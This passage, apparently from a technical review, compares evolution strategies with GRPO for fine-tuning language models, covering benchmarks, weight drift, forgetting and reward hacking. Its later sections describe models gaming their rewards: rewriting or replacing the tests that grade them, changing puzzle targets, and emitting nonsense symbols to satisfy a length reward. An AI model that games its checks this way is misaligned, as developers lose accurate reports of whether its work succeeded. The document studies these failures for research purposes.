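ES gained more problems than Oat-Zero on every benchmark and lost far fewer, which is good evidence that ES does more than preserve the original model. When Oat-Zero lost a problem, it often gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so drawing more samples would not help. ES also beat Oat-Zero under voting, a clearer result than Ba and colleagues found.

ES's advantage shrank on the largest model in this comparison, which had 32 billion weights. ES beat the published GRPO model, SimpleRL-Zoo, on Minerva but was only competitive with it on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The published models had different training budgets, and their developers had no reason to aim for a high Pass@K. ESSA, which searches over far fewer numbers, had about the same Pass@8 as GRPO at 32 and 72 billion weights. These results do not support the idea that ES's advantage over policy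 gradients grows with model size.

### Agent tasks

An agent acts over many turns, for example by calling tools or clicking on web pages, and often gets a reward only at the end. If ES tolerates long tasks better than policy gradients do, its advantage should grow with the number of turns. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic ESOpt* using Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells, with 32 training and 32 test puzzles for each number of blanks. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, can fill at most one cell per turn, so the number of blanks sets the minimum number of turns.

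The method is the usual z-scored ES, except that the noise scale σ starts large and falls along a cosine curve to a smaller value, so the search is broad at first and finer later. Scores are the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Blank cells | Untuned | PPO | GRPO | ES, fixed σ | ES, falling σ | Hours, GRPO | Hours, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5 | 90.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
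| 10 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 13.1 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 53.1 | 19.0 | 9.4 |

Estimated computation was similar for GRPO and ES, but ES took about half the time on the same four GPUs. PPO did best on the shortest puzzles, GRPO on the middle ones and ES on the longest. This order fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. At 15 blanks, ES led by 12.5 points, or four puzzles out of 32, and with a fixed σ it led by less than one puzzle. Zheng and colleagues' error ranges come from repeated tests of one trained model, not from repeated training.

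ES also depended on its settings. Letting σ fall to zero cut the score at 15 blanks to 28.1%, and fixed-σ ES with 16 perturbed models instead of 32 ended at 22.9%. GRPO was just as sensitive. The table shows the better of two GRPO runs, the one that sampled training answers at a temperature of 1. The other used 0.7 and scored 44.8% at 10 blanks instead of 67.7%. With only that run, ES would have appeared to beat GRPO by 18 points on those puzzles instead of losing by 5.

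They also trained the same model to use tools. ES used 16 perturbed models per update and about half of GRPO's estimated computation. Here ES beat GRPO even on single answers. On competition mathematics with a Python tool, ES raised accuracy from 63.0% to 76.8%, while GRPO raised it to 68.8%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, the untuned model scored 55.8%, GRPO 58.3% and ES 70.8%. On questions about scanned documents, the scores were 40.3%, 48.0% and 52.5%, in the same order.

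The largest agent experiment has no reinforcement learning baseline, because Zheng and colleagues judged full reinforcement learning impractical for a 27-billion-weight model on four GPUs. ES raised Qwen3.5-27B from 29.5% to 36.2% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 browser tasks. Trace2Skill, which writes advice for the model's prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, reached 33.9% alone. Combining it with ES raised the score to 36.4%, about four more tasks than Trace2Skill alone.

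### Small and large training sets

The comparisons differ on which method gives better single answers, and the differences correlate more closely with training set size than with model size or task length.

| Comparison | Training problems | What the runs held equal | Better on single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Sudoku | 32 per length | Computation, roughly | Depends on length |
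| Zheng and colleagues, tool use | 400 and 50 | Nothing (ES had about half the computation) | ES |
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | 200 | Number of answers | ES |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 200 per task | Nothing (ES had two training lengths) | Even, then ES |
| Qiu and colleagues, mathematics | Several thousand | Nothing (published models) | Best published model |
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | About 7,500 | Computation | GRPO |
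| *Beyond the Best Guess*, GSM8K | About 7,500 | Computation, roughly | GRPO |

ES was mostly more accurate with a few hundred training problems or fewer, and policy gradients were more accurate with thousands. One possible reason is that GRPO adjusts the probability of every token in every answer, so it can overfit to the solutions of a small set of problems. ES receives only a few dozen scores per update, which makes overfitting harder. With thousands of problems, GRPO's more detailed signal becomes an advantage.

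The pattern is only suggestive, because the tasks, models and baselines change along with the number of problems. A consistent search procedure also helps on Countdown and Sudoku, and a single change to the weights may improve it across all the puzzles. None of these experiments varied only the size of the training set. Doing so with one model and one task, after tuning both methods, would show whether size matters.

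## Weight drift and forgetting

In the four-task comparison on Qwen3-4B, ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but ES changed the weights far more. After training on Countdown, the distance from the original weights was 1.00 for the GRPO model and 87.28 for the ES model, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Hoy and colleagues explain the gap by splitting an ES update into a small step that improves performance on the task and a much larger random step that doesn't affect the reward. Researchers disagree about whether the random step damages the model's other abilities.

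### Progress on the task and a random walk

Consider a direction in which moving the weights has no effect on the reward. Gradient descent stays still along it, because the slope is zero. ES still moves, because each perturbation has a random part along it, and the update adds these parts up. Nearly all of the step's length, which Dailey and colleagues put at α√(d/N), lies in such directions. The steps are independent from one update to the next, so their squared lengths add. After T updates of d weights, the average squared distance from the starting point is

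‖θ_T − θ_0‖² = α²Td/N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30, so a typical weight moves by 0.000137 per update. Random steps partly cancel, so 100 updates move it only 10 times as far, or 0.00137. Multiplying by √d, which is about 63,400 for 4.02 billion weights, gives a predicted distance of 86.8 for the whole model. A single perturbation has a length of σ√d, or about 95 at their σ of 0.0015. By this estimate, the training run moved the model about as far as one perturbation does.

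By comparison, the useful part of each update, its component along the gradient, averages at most α, so 100 updates could move the model at most 0.075 in that direction, even if the gradient's direction never changed.

The model trained on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates each, and its distance from the original kept growing as the formula predicts.

| After training on | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | GRPO distance |
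|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

In separate runs of 500 updates, the squared distance grew linearly, with a slope 3.6% below the prediction on Qwen3-4B and 2.4% above it on Llama-3.2-3B. The formula has no fitted constants, so the close match is strong evidence that nearly all of the movement is random. The clearest exceptions were the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, many of which moved quickly at first and then stopped. They make up a tiny share of the weights.

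GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps. Nothing similar slows ES, because its steps stay the same length even when the model has nothing left to learn.

### Two different solutions with similar accuracy

After fine-tuning on Countdown, 88% of GRPO's weight changes were smaller than 0.00001, compared with 3.8% of ES's. Hoy and colleagues also measured stable rank, which indicates how many directions a change to a weight matrix is spread over. It averaged 60 for GRPO and 1,100 for ES.

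The weight changes from ES and GRPO were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.0001. The theory predicts about √(r/d), where r is the number of directions that matter for the task. Setting r = 100 gives 0.00016, but nobody has measured r. If ES had made GRPO's entire change and then added a random walk, the cosine would be 1.00/87.28, or 0.011, about a hundred times the measured value. Either most of GRPO's change is also irrelevant to the task, or the two methods improve the model in different ways.

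Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between the two solutions. When they mixed the two sets of weights in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, accuracy changed smoothly, and some mixtures did better than both trained models. These results fit the idea that most of the distance between the models lies in directions that don't affect the tasks.

They also moved the original model's weights in a straight line along each method's change. Along GRPO's direction, task accuracy rose within a very short distance and fell soon after the point where training had ended. Along the ES direction, it rose gradually over a much longer distance. On tests of general ability, moving along the ES direction did about as much damage as moving equally far in a random direction, while GRPO's direction did more damage per unit of distance. An ES change 87 times as long as GRPO's therefore does less than 87 times the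 damage. The result also suggests that, before an ES run, a developer could check for likely damage with little compute by adding random noise of the predicted length to the model and testing it.

### Evidence of forgetting

Changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect Countdown may still affect other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown puzzles for up to 500 updates. At each checkpoint they tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. With ES, Countdown performance had nearly stopped improving after 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

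The timing fits a random walk that continues after learning has stopped. But the experiment covers only one model, one training task and one test of other abilities. If accuracy rose at first, measuring the fall from the best checkpoint also makes it look larger than measuring it from the untuned model would. GRPO also trained with a KL penalty, and ES had no equivalent.

The penalty probably doesn't explain GRPO's stability, because Hoy and colleagues left it out and the weights still moved little under GRPO. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and instruction-following with IFEval. Scores are in percent. The second column divides the ES distance by the length of one perturbation.

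| After training on | ES distance, in perturbations | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 0.9 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 1.3 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 1.6 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BoolQ | 1.8 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

MMLU scores fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. MMLU has too many questions for chance in their selection to explain a fall that large. IFEval scores rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO, but IFEval has only 541 prompts, so these changes amount to 12 and 7 prompts.

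Models also forgot more of what they had just learned with ES than with GRPO. On average over three seeds, Qwen3-4B's Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% as ES trained it on the other three tasks, although the final score varied widely between seeds. With GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy, measured with one seed, fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. ES training sometimes improved accuracy on other tasks. Qwen3-4B's chemistry accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.5% before ES had trained it on any chemistry.

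The KL divergence from the original model shows the same spread of side effects. After Countdown training on Qwen3-4B, the divergence on Countdown was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. This agrees with the low KL divergence Qiu and colleagues found for ES in an experiment on concise answers, which measured only the trained task. But on chemistry and BoolQ, which neither method had trained on yet, the divergence was 0.13 for ES and 0.04 to 0.05 for GRPO.

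Hoy and colleagues calculated the ratio of the shift each stage caused on the other three tasks to the shift it caused on the task being trained. Over the whole sequence, this ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO. The standard deviation across the three ES seeds was 0.41, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. On Llama-3.2-3B, the total shift after four tasks was about the same for both methods on BoolQ and larger for GRPO on chemistry.

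### Evidence that other abilities survive

The three models that Ba and colleagues trained on GSM8K show less damage on the five other tasks. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did, but its average Pass@1 on the other tasks changed by only 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points. GRPO raised average Pass@1 by 0.7, 2.3 and 0.9 points, while ES kept its lead on Pass@32.

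To find out which weight changes mattered, they then reset every weight in each finished ES model that had changed by less than a threshold to its original value. The table gives Pass@1 on GSM8K, in percent.

| Changes undone | Share of changes | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.4 | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Up to 0.001 | 78–79% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 91.5 |
| Up to 0.0015 | 92–93% | 72.1 | 78.4 | 91.7 |
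| Up to 0.002 | 98% | 70.7 | 77.9 | 91.8 |
| All (untuned model) | 100% | 70.3 | 77.7 | 91.8 |

The two smaller models kept nearly all their gains after losing almost four fifths of their changes. On Qwen2.5-7B, ES had lowered accuracy slightly, so undoing its changes restored the original model. The table seems to support the paper's claim that a small subset of changes produces the gains.

The experiment doesn't establish that the useful signal is concentrated in a few weights, because the same result would occur if the signal were spread evenly over all of them. Each change would then be mostly noise plus a very small amount of signal, and the two would tend to have the same sign in the largest changes. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest fifth of the changes would carry about two thirds of the signal. Undoing a random four fifths of the changes would be a useful control, since it would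 keep only one fifth of an evenly spread signal.

The largest changes were mainly in the normalisation layers, and Ba and colleagues suggest that ES may adapt the model through these layers and the attention matrices. Rounding may also have caused these changes. In two of the models, the largest changes were exactly 3/256 and 1/64, which are whole steps in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. These steps are wider for larger values, and the scaling factors in normalisation layers are often large.

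The thresholding experiment provides only indirect evidence about forgetting, because it tested the reduced models on the task they were trained on. It shows that much of the drift is unnecessary for that task, but not whether removing the drift would protect other abilities.

### Small training sets or long walks

Ba and colleagues think overfitting caused the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found. Abdi and colleagues scored their models on the same 200 puzzles in each of 500 updates, while Ba and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems.

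The random walk also went farther in some studies than in others. The predicted distance divided by the length of a perturbation is (α/σ)√(T/N), which doesn't depend on model size.

| Study | Training problems | Updates | α/σ | N | Distance, in perturbations | Other abilities under ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | 200 | 500 | 1/2 | 30 | 2.0 | HellaSwag down about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues | 200 for each of 4 tasks | 400 | 1/2 | 30 | 1.8 | MMLU down 3.7 points, IFEval up 2.2 |
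| Ba and colleagues | About 7,500 | About 230 | 1/6 | 32 | 0.5 | Average of five tasks within 1.4 points |

The weights of Ba and colleagues' models moved about a quarter as far, mainly because of a smaller step size. The sequential runs support distance as the explanation for forgetting. After one task, at a distance of 0.9 perturbations, MMLU was the same under ES and GRPO, and the ES score fell further behind as the distance grew. The longer runs that damaged performance on earlier tasks used 300 updates per task, and their predicted distance after four tasks was 3.2 perturbations. Overfitting is also an odd explanation for a drop on HellaSwag, since a model that had overfitted to 200 puzzles should first do worse on new puzzles.

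The best test keeps the training set fixed and changes only how far the weights drift. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* by training Qwen2.5-3B on 200 Countdown puzzles with three population sizes. The table gives the mean change in accuracy over three runs, in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

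| Population | Countdown | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 (0.3) | −8.2 (9.0) | −6.5 (2.6) | −5.2 (4.7) |
| 128 | +48.6 (0.9) | +0.5 (2.0) | −2.4 (0.7) | −0.6 (1.9) |
| 256 | +48.4 (1.1) | +0.1 (1.7) | 0.0 (1.7) | +0.3 (1.8) |

With 256 models, the predicted walk is about a third as long as with 30, and the average loss disappeared even though the training set was no larger. Countdown accuracy on new puzzles was high at every population size, so there was no sign of severe overfitting. The random walk is therefore a better explanation than overfitting, although the wide spread at N = 30 makes the size of the loss uncertain.

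Schweighofer and colleagues also found that the losses were often temporary. In one run, the HellaSwag score fell by 8 points over 300 updates but recovered by the end, as one might expect if the walk can also lead back to better weights. Training on GSM8K caused no marked loss on average. GRPO also caused forgetting when used to train on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, mostly by lowering GSM8K scores. Across all their settings, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO. The paper shares authors with the work of Qiu and colleagues, which gives them an interest in defending ES, but its results still show that ES causes more forgetting than GRPO at the usual population size.

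### Pulling the weights back

Raising the population from 30 to 256 takes 8.5 times as many forward passes. Schweighofer and colleagues propose a remedy that needs fewer, anchored weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly back towards its original value after each update. If the pull removes 1% of the accumulated change per update, for example, the random walk never drifts further than it would in about 50 updates without the pull. The reward still moves the weights in useful directions, so progress there can continue.

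Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), the laboratory's own summary, reports that this cut the average loss on other tasks from about 5 points to nearly zero with 30 models and preserved the gain on the trained task. It added 1% to 2% to the running time. The program keeps a copy of the original weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU one layer at a time.

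The outputs on other tasks then shifted about as little as under GRPO, even though the weights had moved much further. Cognizant concludes that the size of the weight change alone doesn't cause forgetting. Hoy and colleagues' results suggest that random movement does little harm until it passes a certain distance, which would explain how the weights can move much further than under GRPO without much forgetting.

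The main uncertainty is about much longer runs. With α at half of σ, a run as long as Qiu and colleagues' 2,500 updates on Sudoku would move the model about 4.4 times the length of one perturbation, more than twice as far as in Abdi and colleagues' experiment. Lost abilities may also become less likely to return over time. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on narrow data and found that the model's outputs changed quickly, while accumulated noise in the updates slowly degraded the internal representations behind the lost abilities.

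## Reward hacking: the claim and the evidence

In reward hacking, the score rises while the ability it was meant to measure stays poor or gets worse, whereas forgetting damages abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts hacks by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, gaps in how a reward checks reasoning, a judge's blind spots, or the environment itself, as when a coding model rewrites the tests that grade it.

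Qiu and colleagues list a lower tendency toward reward hacking among the main advantages of ES over reinforcement learning, and they repeat the claim in their ICML 2026 poster. Their evidence is a single experiment on answer length, a surface feature.

### Training a model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, using the reward

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

where y is the model's answer, s is the shortest correct answer and len counts characters. For the prompt "Solve: 3 + 5 =", s is "8", so a polite 50-character reply scores −49. The formula never checks whether the answer is right. "8", "7" and "#" all score 0, the maximum.

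Training used only two prompts, this sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. The test used eight others, asking for things like the capital of France and the number of days in a week, with 20 sampled answers to each. ES used 30 perturbed models per update, with σ at 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.0015 and α at half of σ. GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt, so both methods generated 60 answers per update. Each setting ran for 1,000 updates with four random seeds. For GRPO, Qiu and colleagues also varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, trying zero and ten values from 0.01 to 1.

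They measured both the reward and the KL divergence from the original model. Each token adds r − ln r − 1 to the divergence, where r is the original model's probability for that token divided by the tuned model's. This is 0 if the two probabilities are equal. If the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.9, the token adds 0.43 if the original gave it 0.3, and 5.8 if the original gave it 0.001. Strings that the original model would almost never write therefore produce a large divergence, and penalizing the divergence discourages them.

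The table shows the settings with a mean reward above 0.85. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the reward so that a perfect length scores 1 and a miss of 2,000 characters scores 0.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
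| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

When GRPO hacked the reward, the model wrote short strings of nonsensical symbols. A stronger KL penalty prevented this. ES never hacked the reward, even without a KL penalty, and its results varied less between seeds. Across all the saved checkpoints, ES gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

Few GRPO settings let the model learn enough without breaking it. In a second set of runs, Qiu and colleagues tried four learning rates. At the two lowest, rewards stayed close to the original model's whatever the penalty β. GRPO earned a reward above 0.85 only at the highest learning rate with β at 0 or 0.01, and it sometimes hacked the reward in those settings.

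### Limits of the experiment

This evidence comes from an experiment run by the people proposing ES, and it covers one model, one toy reward and one kind of hack. The details of the experiment weaken the evidence further.

The table leaves out the runs that hacked, so when Qiu and colleagues say that ES reached a reward comparable to GRPO's with β at 0 or 0.01, they are comparing it with GRPO runs that also didn't hack. A model that answered every test question with one symbol would miss the right length by about two characters on average and score 0.999, so the hacked runs may have scored well above every row in the table. Leaving them out may also explain why the KL divergence is lowest for GRPO with no penalty, although a penalty should lower it.

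Qiu and colleagues don't say how many GRPO runs hacked. None of the 12 ES runs did (three values of σ with four seeds each), but if each run had a 22% chance of hacking, there would still be no hacking in 12 runs about 5% of the time. A forum post about the paper, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, reports "a couple of examples" of hacking by ES, but the paper reports none.

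KL divergence is also an indirect measure of whether the answers stay correct. Qiu and colleagues measured it on eight short questions similar to the training prompts. Hoy and colleagues found that ES can shift a model's outputs more than GRPO does on tasks outside the training set.

The most important limit of this evidence is that the reward didn't favour the hack. The honest answer, "8", gets the same reward as "#", and a 7-billion-parameter model can easily produce it. Reward hacking is a greater danger when the honest answer is hard to produce and the hack is easy.

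The accuracy comparisons between ES and policy gradients don't provide the missing evidence on reward hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that when a program checks a mathematical answer, the reward and the real goal are nearly the same, so there is no loophole to find.

### Does a hack need good neighbours?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists reward hacking because it optimises a distribution of models around the current weights, whereas reinforcement learning optimises a single model. They argue that a model that hacks its reward seldom has other high-scoring models near it.

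Near a solution with reward R, the average reward of the perturbed models is roughly R − σ²K/2, where K is the sum of the reward's downward curvatures in all directions. A large K means the solution is fragile. Suppose an honest solution has a reward of 0.6 and a K of 100,000, and a hack has a reward of 1.0. The table compares a fragile hack, with a K of 1.2 million, and a sturdier one, with the same K as the honest solution. All the numbers are assumptions.

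| Solution | Reward at the solution | Average reward nearby, σ = 0.0005 | Average reward nearby, σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Fragile hack | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Sturdy hack | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

ES prefers the honest solution to the fragile hack at σ = 0.001 but not at σ = 0.0005, with the preference changing at about 0.00085. It prefers the sturdy hack to the honest solution at both values. The explanation therefore works only if hacks are more fragile than honest solutions and σ is large enough for the difference to matter. As a commenter on the forum post objected, ES with a very small σ follows nearly the ordinary gradient of the expected reward, which policy-gradient methods also estimate. The experiment included σ = 0.0005, but that setting isn't among those that scored above 0.85, so it provides little evidence about whether a smaller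 σ allows reward hacking.

The random walk gives the explanation some support. With α at half of σ and 30 models, 1,000 updates should move the weights about 2.9 times the length of one perturbation. A hack that noise easily destroys would be unlikely to survive such a run.

But honest solutions can also have low-scoring neighbours in parameter space, as the late stages of Dailey and colleagues' runs showed. ES still reached those solutions, so it may also reach hacks whose neighbours score poorly.

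Evidence from reinforcement learning on whether hacks are fragile is mixed. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that links hacking to sharp optima, where small weight changes have large effects, and that reduces hacking by smoothing the optimisation. The paper also tests two such methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights whose close neighbours also do well, and gradient regularisation penalises large gradients. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured the true reward on versions without the loophole.

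| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Updates restricted to five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

SAM and gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, so this hack persisted even when training favoured flat regions. The method that worked restricts each update to directions found in a short run of clean supervised training. ES has no such restriction, since it perturbs all the weights in random directions. The comparison with ES is indirect, however, because SAM checks a single unfavourable direction, while ES averages over many random ones.

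A researcher could easily test this directly by adding noise of increasing size to a model that has learned to hack and to one that has learned to solve the task, then plotting how fast the reward falls for each. Someone suggests essentially this test in another comment on the forum post, but doubts that hacks are more brittle in general. Whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends on what the developer wanted, which has no obvious connection to the curvature of the reward.

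### Rare hacks and rare successes

Qiu and colleagues also argue that sampling makes hacking more likely. GRPO samples each token at random, so every token is another chance to produce a hack, such as a nonsense symbol that ends the answer early. If such an answer has a probability of 0.1%, it would appear about 60 times among the 60,000 answers in a GRPO run. ES used greedy decoding, so a perturbed model would write the symbol only if the noise made it the most probable next token.

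This explanation of the conciseness result is plausible, but it relies partly on greedy decoding, which ES doesn't require. Repeating the experiment with sampled answers would show how much greedy decoding matters.

ES also dilutes rare events when each perturbed model answers many questions. If a rewarded hack appears once in a GRPO group of eight answers and the other seven score 0, the hack gets an advantage of about 2.6. If the same hack is one of 200 answers from a perturbed model, it raises that model's mean reward by 0.005. In the earlier worked example, where the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0374, this would raise the model's z-score by only about 0.13.

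A model that legitimately solves a hard problem for the first time gets the same advantage of 2.6 from GRPO and the same extra 0.005 from ES. Dilution makes ES slow to learn from any rare event, good or bad. This may partly explain why ES improved less than GRPO on GSM8K in the experiments of Ba and colleagues.

Dilution can't explain the conciseness result either, because each perturbed model in that experiment answered only two prompts. If noise shortened one answer from 101 characters to a single symbol, the model's mean reward would rise by 50 characters.

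Dilution also does not help against a hack that a weight change can turn on across many problems. If one perturbed model hacks 20 of its 200 answers, its mean rises by 0.1, which would put it more than two standard deviations above the average. If one model out of 30 hacks every answer and the rest score zero, its z-score is 5.4 and the update moves strongly towards it. A trick like rewriting a test file works on every problem, so a perturbation can reveal it.

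Greedy decoding does not prevent reward hacking once the hack has become the model's usual behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model trained with GRPO hacked in 96.3% of answers with greedy decoding and 85.0% with ordinary sampling. In a 3-billion-weight model, the figures were 60.7% and 60.0%.

### Hacks found by evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods have exploited flawed objectives for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from 90 submissions. Two of its categories cover objectives that rewarded the wrong thing and software bugs that evolution exploited. In one account, simulated creatures rewarded for moving fast grew tall and rigid and earned their score by falling over. In another, a system meant to repair a sorting program produced one that always returned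 an empty list, which has no items out of order. One evolved program deleted the files containing the correct outputs, and the scoring program then gave it full marks. Babak Hodjat and Risto Miikkulainen, who co-wrote the ES paper with Qiu, also co-wrote this collection.

Most of these systems selected the best individuals and bred from them, while ES averages over all the perturbations. They show that avoiding gradients doesn't prevent hacking, but they are weaker evidence on whether averaging does.

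Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, provide a closer case. They trained networks with 1.7 million weights to play Atari games, using a simple evolution strategy that scores 798 perturbed networks and takes a weighted average of the best 50. In Qbert, it found a bug that gave enormous scores. One of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points after five hours, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The exploit failed in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts. So the strategy found a hack that was fragile, at least to changes in the game, although averaging over neighbouring networks is supposed to avoid such hacks. Ranking the scores didn't prevent this, even though it stops a huge score from counting for more than first place.

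For language models, the closest thing to outside evidence is that ESSA scored higher than GRPO on a learned reward model, although an independent judge didn't rate its answers as better. This isn't a clear case of reward hacking, but it shows that an evolution strategy can raise a learned reward without a matching gain in quality.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses evolutionary search to find loopholes, but it evolves written strategies and does not change the model's weights. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used ES to train a language model's weights on a coding task with a deliberate loophole and compared the resulting hacking rate with GRPO's.

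### Test-rewriting tasks for reinforcement learning

Researchers built several suitable tasks in 2026 to study hacking under reinforcement learning. The best fit for ES is Countdown-Code, by Khalifa and colleagues, because it uses the same number puzzle as the main ES experiments. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file with the test. It can fill in a correct expression, change the numbers or the target to make the puzzle trivial, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

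The training reward is 1 if the test passes. A second reward, not used in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. An answer counts as a hack if the training reward is 1 and the second reward is 0, so measuring the hacking rate takes almost no extra computation.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO, and only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. They then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which contained a hack, before starting GRPO. The hacking rate started near zero and rose within 100 steps in several models, passing 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, hacked by rewriting the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, changed the target to a number it could reach.

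In *Countdown-Code*, hacking sometimes replaced honest problem-solving that the model had already learned. Some of the hacking also carried over to the ordinary programming problems in HumanEval. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reuses the environment with a set of examples, 10% of which are hacks. With plain reinforcement learning, the model again quickly learned to exploit the test. A method that also rewards resemblance to the examples nearly matched training on the true reward and led to very little hacking.

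Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used harder programming problems from LeetCode and let the models rewrite the function that runs the tests. They trained two models, with about 4 billion and 3 billion weights, using GRPO. Both went through the same three phases with all five random seeds. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many answers but failed, because the new tests still checked their faulty code. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

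Wu and Tang concluded that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, the larger model kept solving honestly and never went back to hacking, though the smaller one did. When they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

This suggests that ES may be prone to reward hacking. If dilution slows its learning from honest successes, honest reward stays scarce for longer, and a hack that works on every problem becomes relatively more attractive. The hacks in this experiment were also common enough to find without token sampling, since many answers attempted them from the first step.

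*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly GRPO can hack when a flawed checker already accepts many wrong answers. Over 320 sampled answers, the share the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the correct share fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. With the settings Qiu and colleagues used on Countdown, 320 answers would be about a twentieth of one ES update. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of updates or answers could therefore make ES look safer only because it had learned less.

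### What a fair trial would need

A fair comparison would start ES and GRPO from the same Countdown-Code models and record both rewards throughout. Two especially useful starting points would be Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack under GRPO without seeing any examples, and Qwen2.5-7B after training on the contaminated examples. The first would test whether ES discovers a hack, and the second whether ES amplifies one the model has already learned.

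The hacking rates should be compared at the same training reward, across several seeds and with every hacked run included. Changing one setting at a time would then test the explanations:

- **Noise scale.** If the neighbourhood protects ES, hacking should increase as σ shrinks.
- **Decoding.** If greedy decoding protects it, hacking should increase when the perturbed models sample their answers.
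- **Problems per model.** If dilution protects it, hacking should increase when each perturbed model answers fewer problems, and honest learning should speed up as well.

A fair comparison also needs a GRPO baseline with a tuned KL penalty and at least one method designed to prevent hacking. Wu and Tang's method measures a pattern associated with shortcuts in the model's activations and lowers the advantage of answers that show it strongly. ES could subtract the same measurement from each answer's score.

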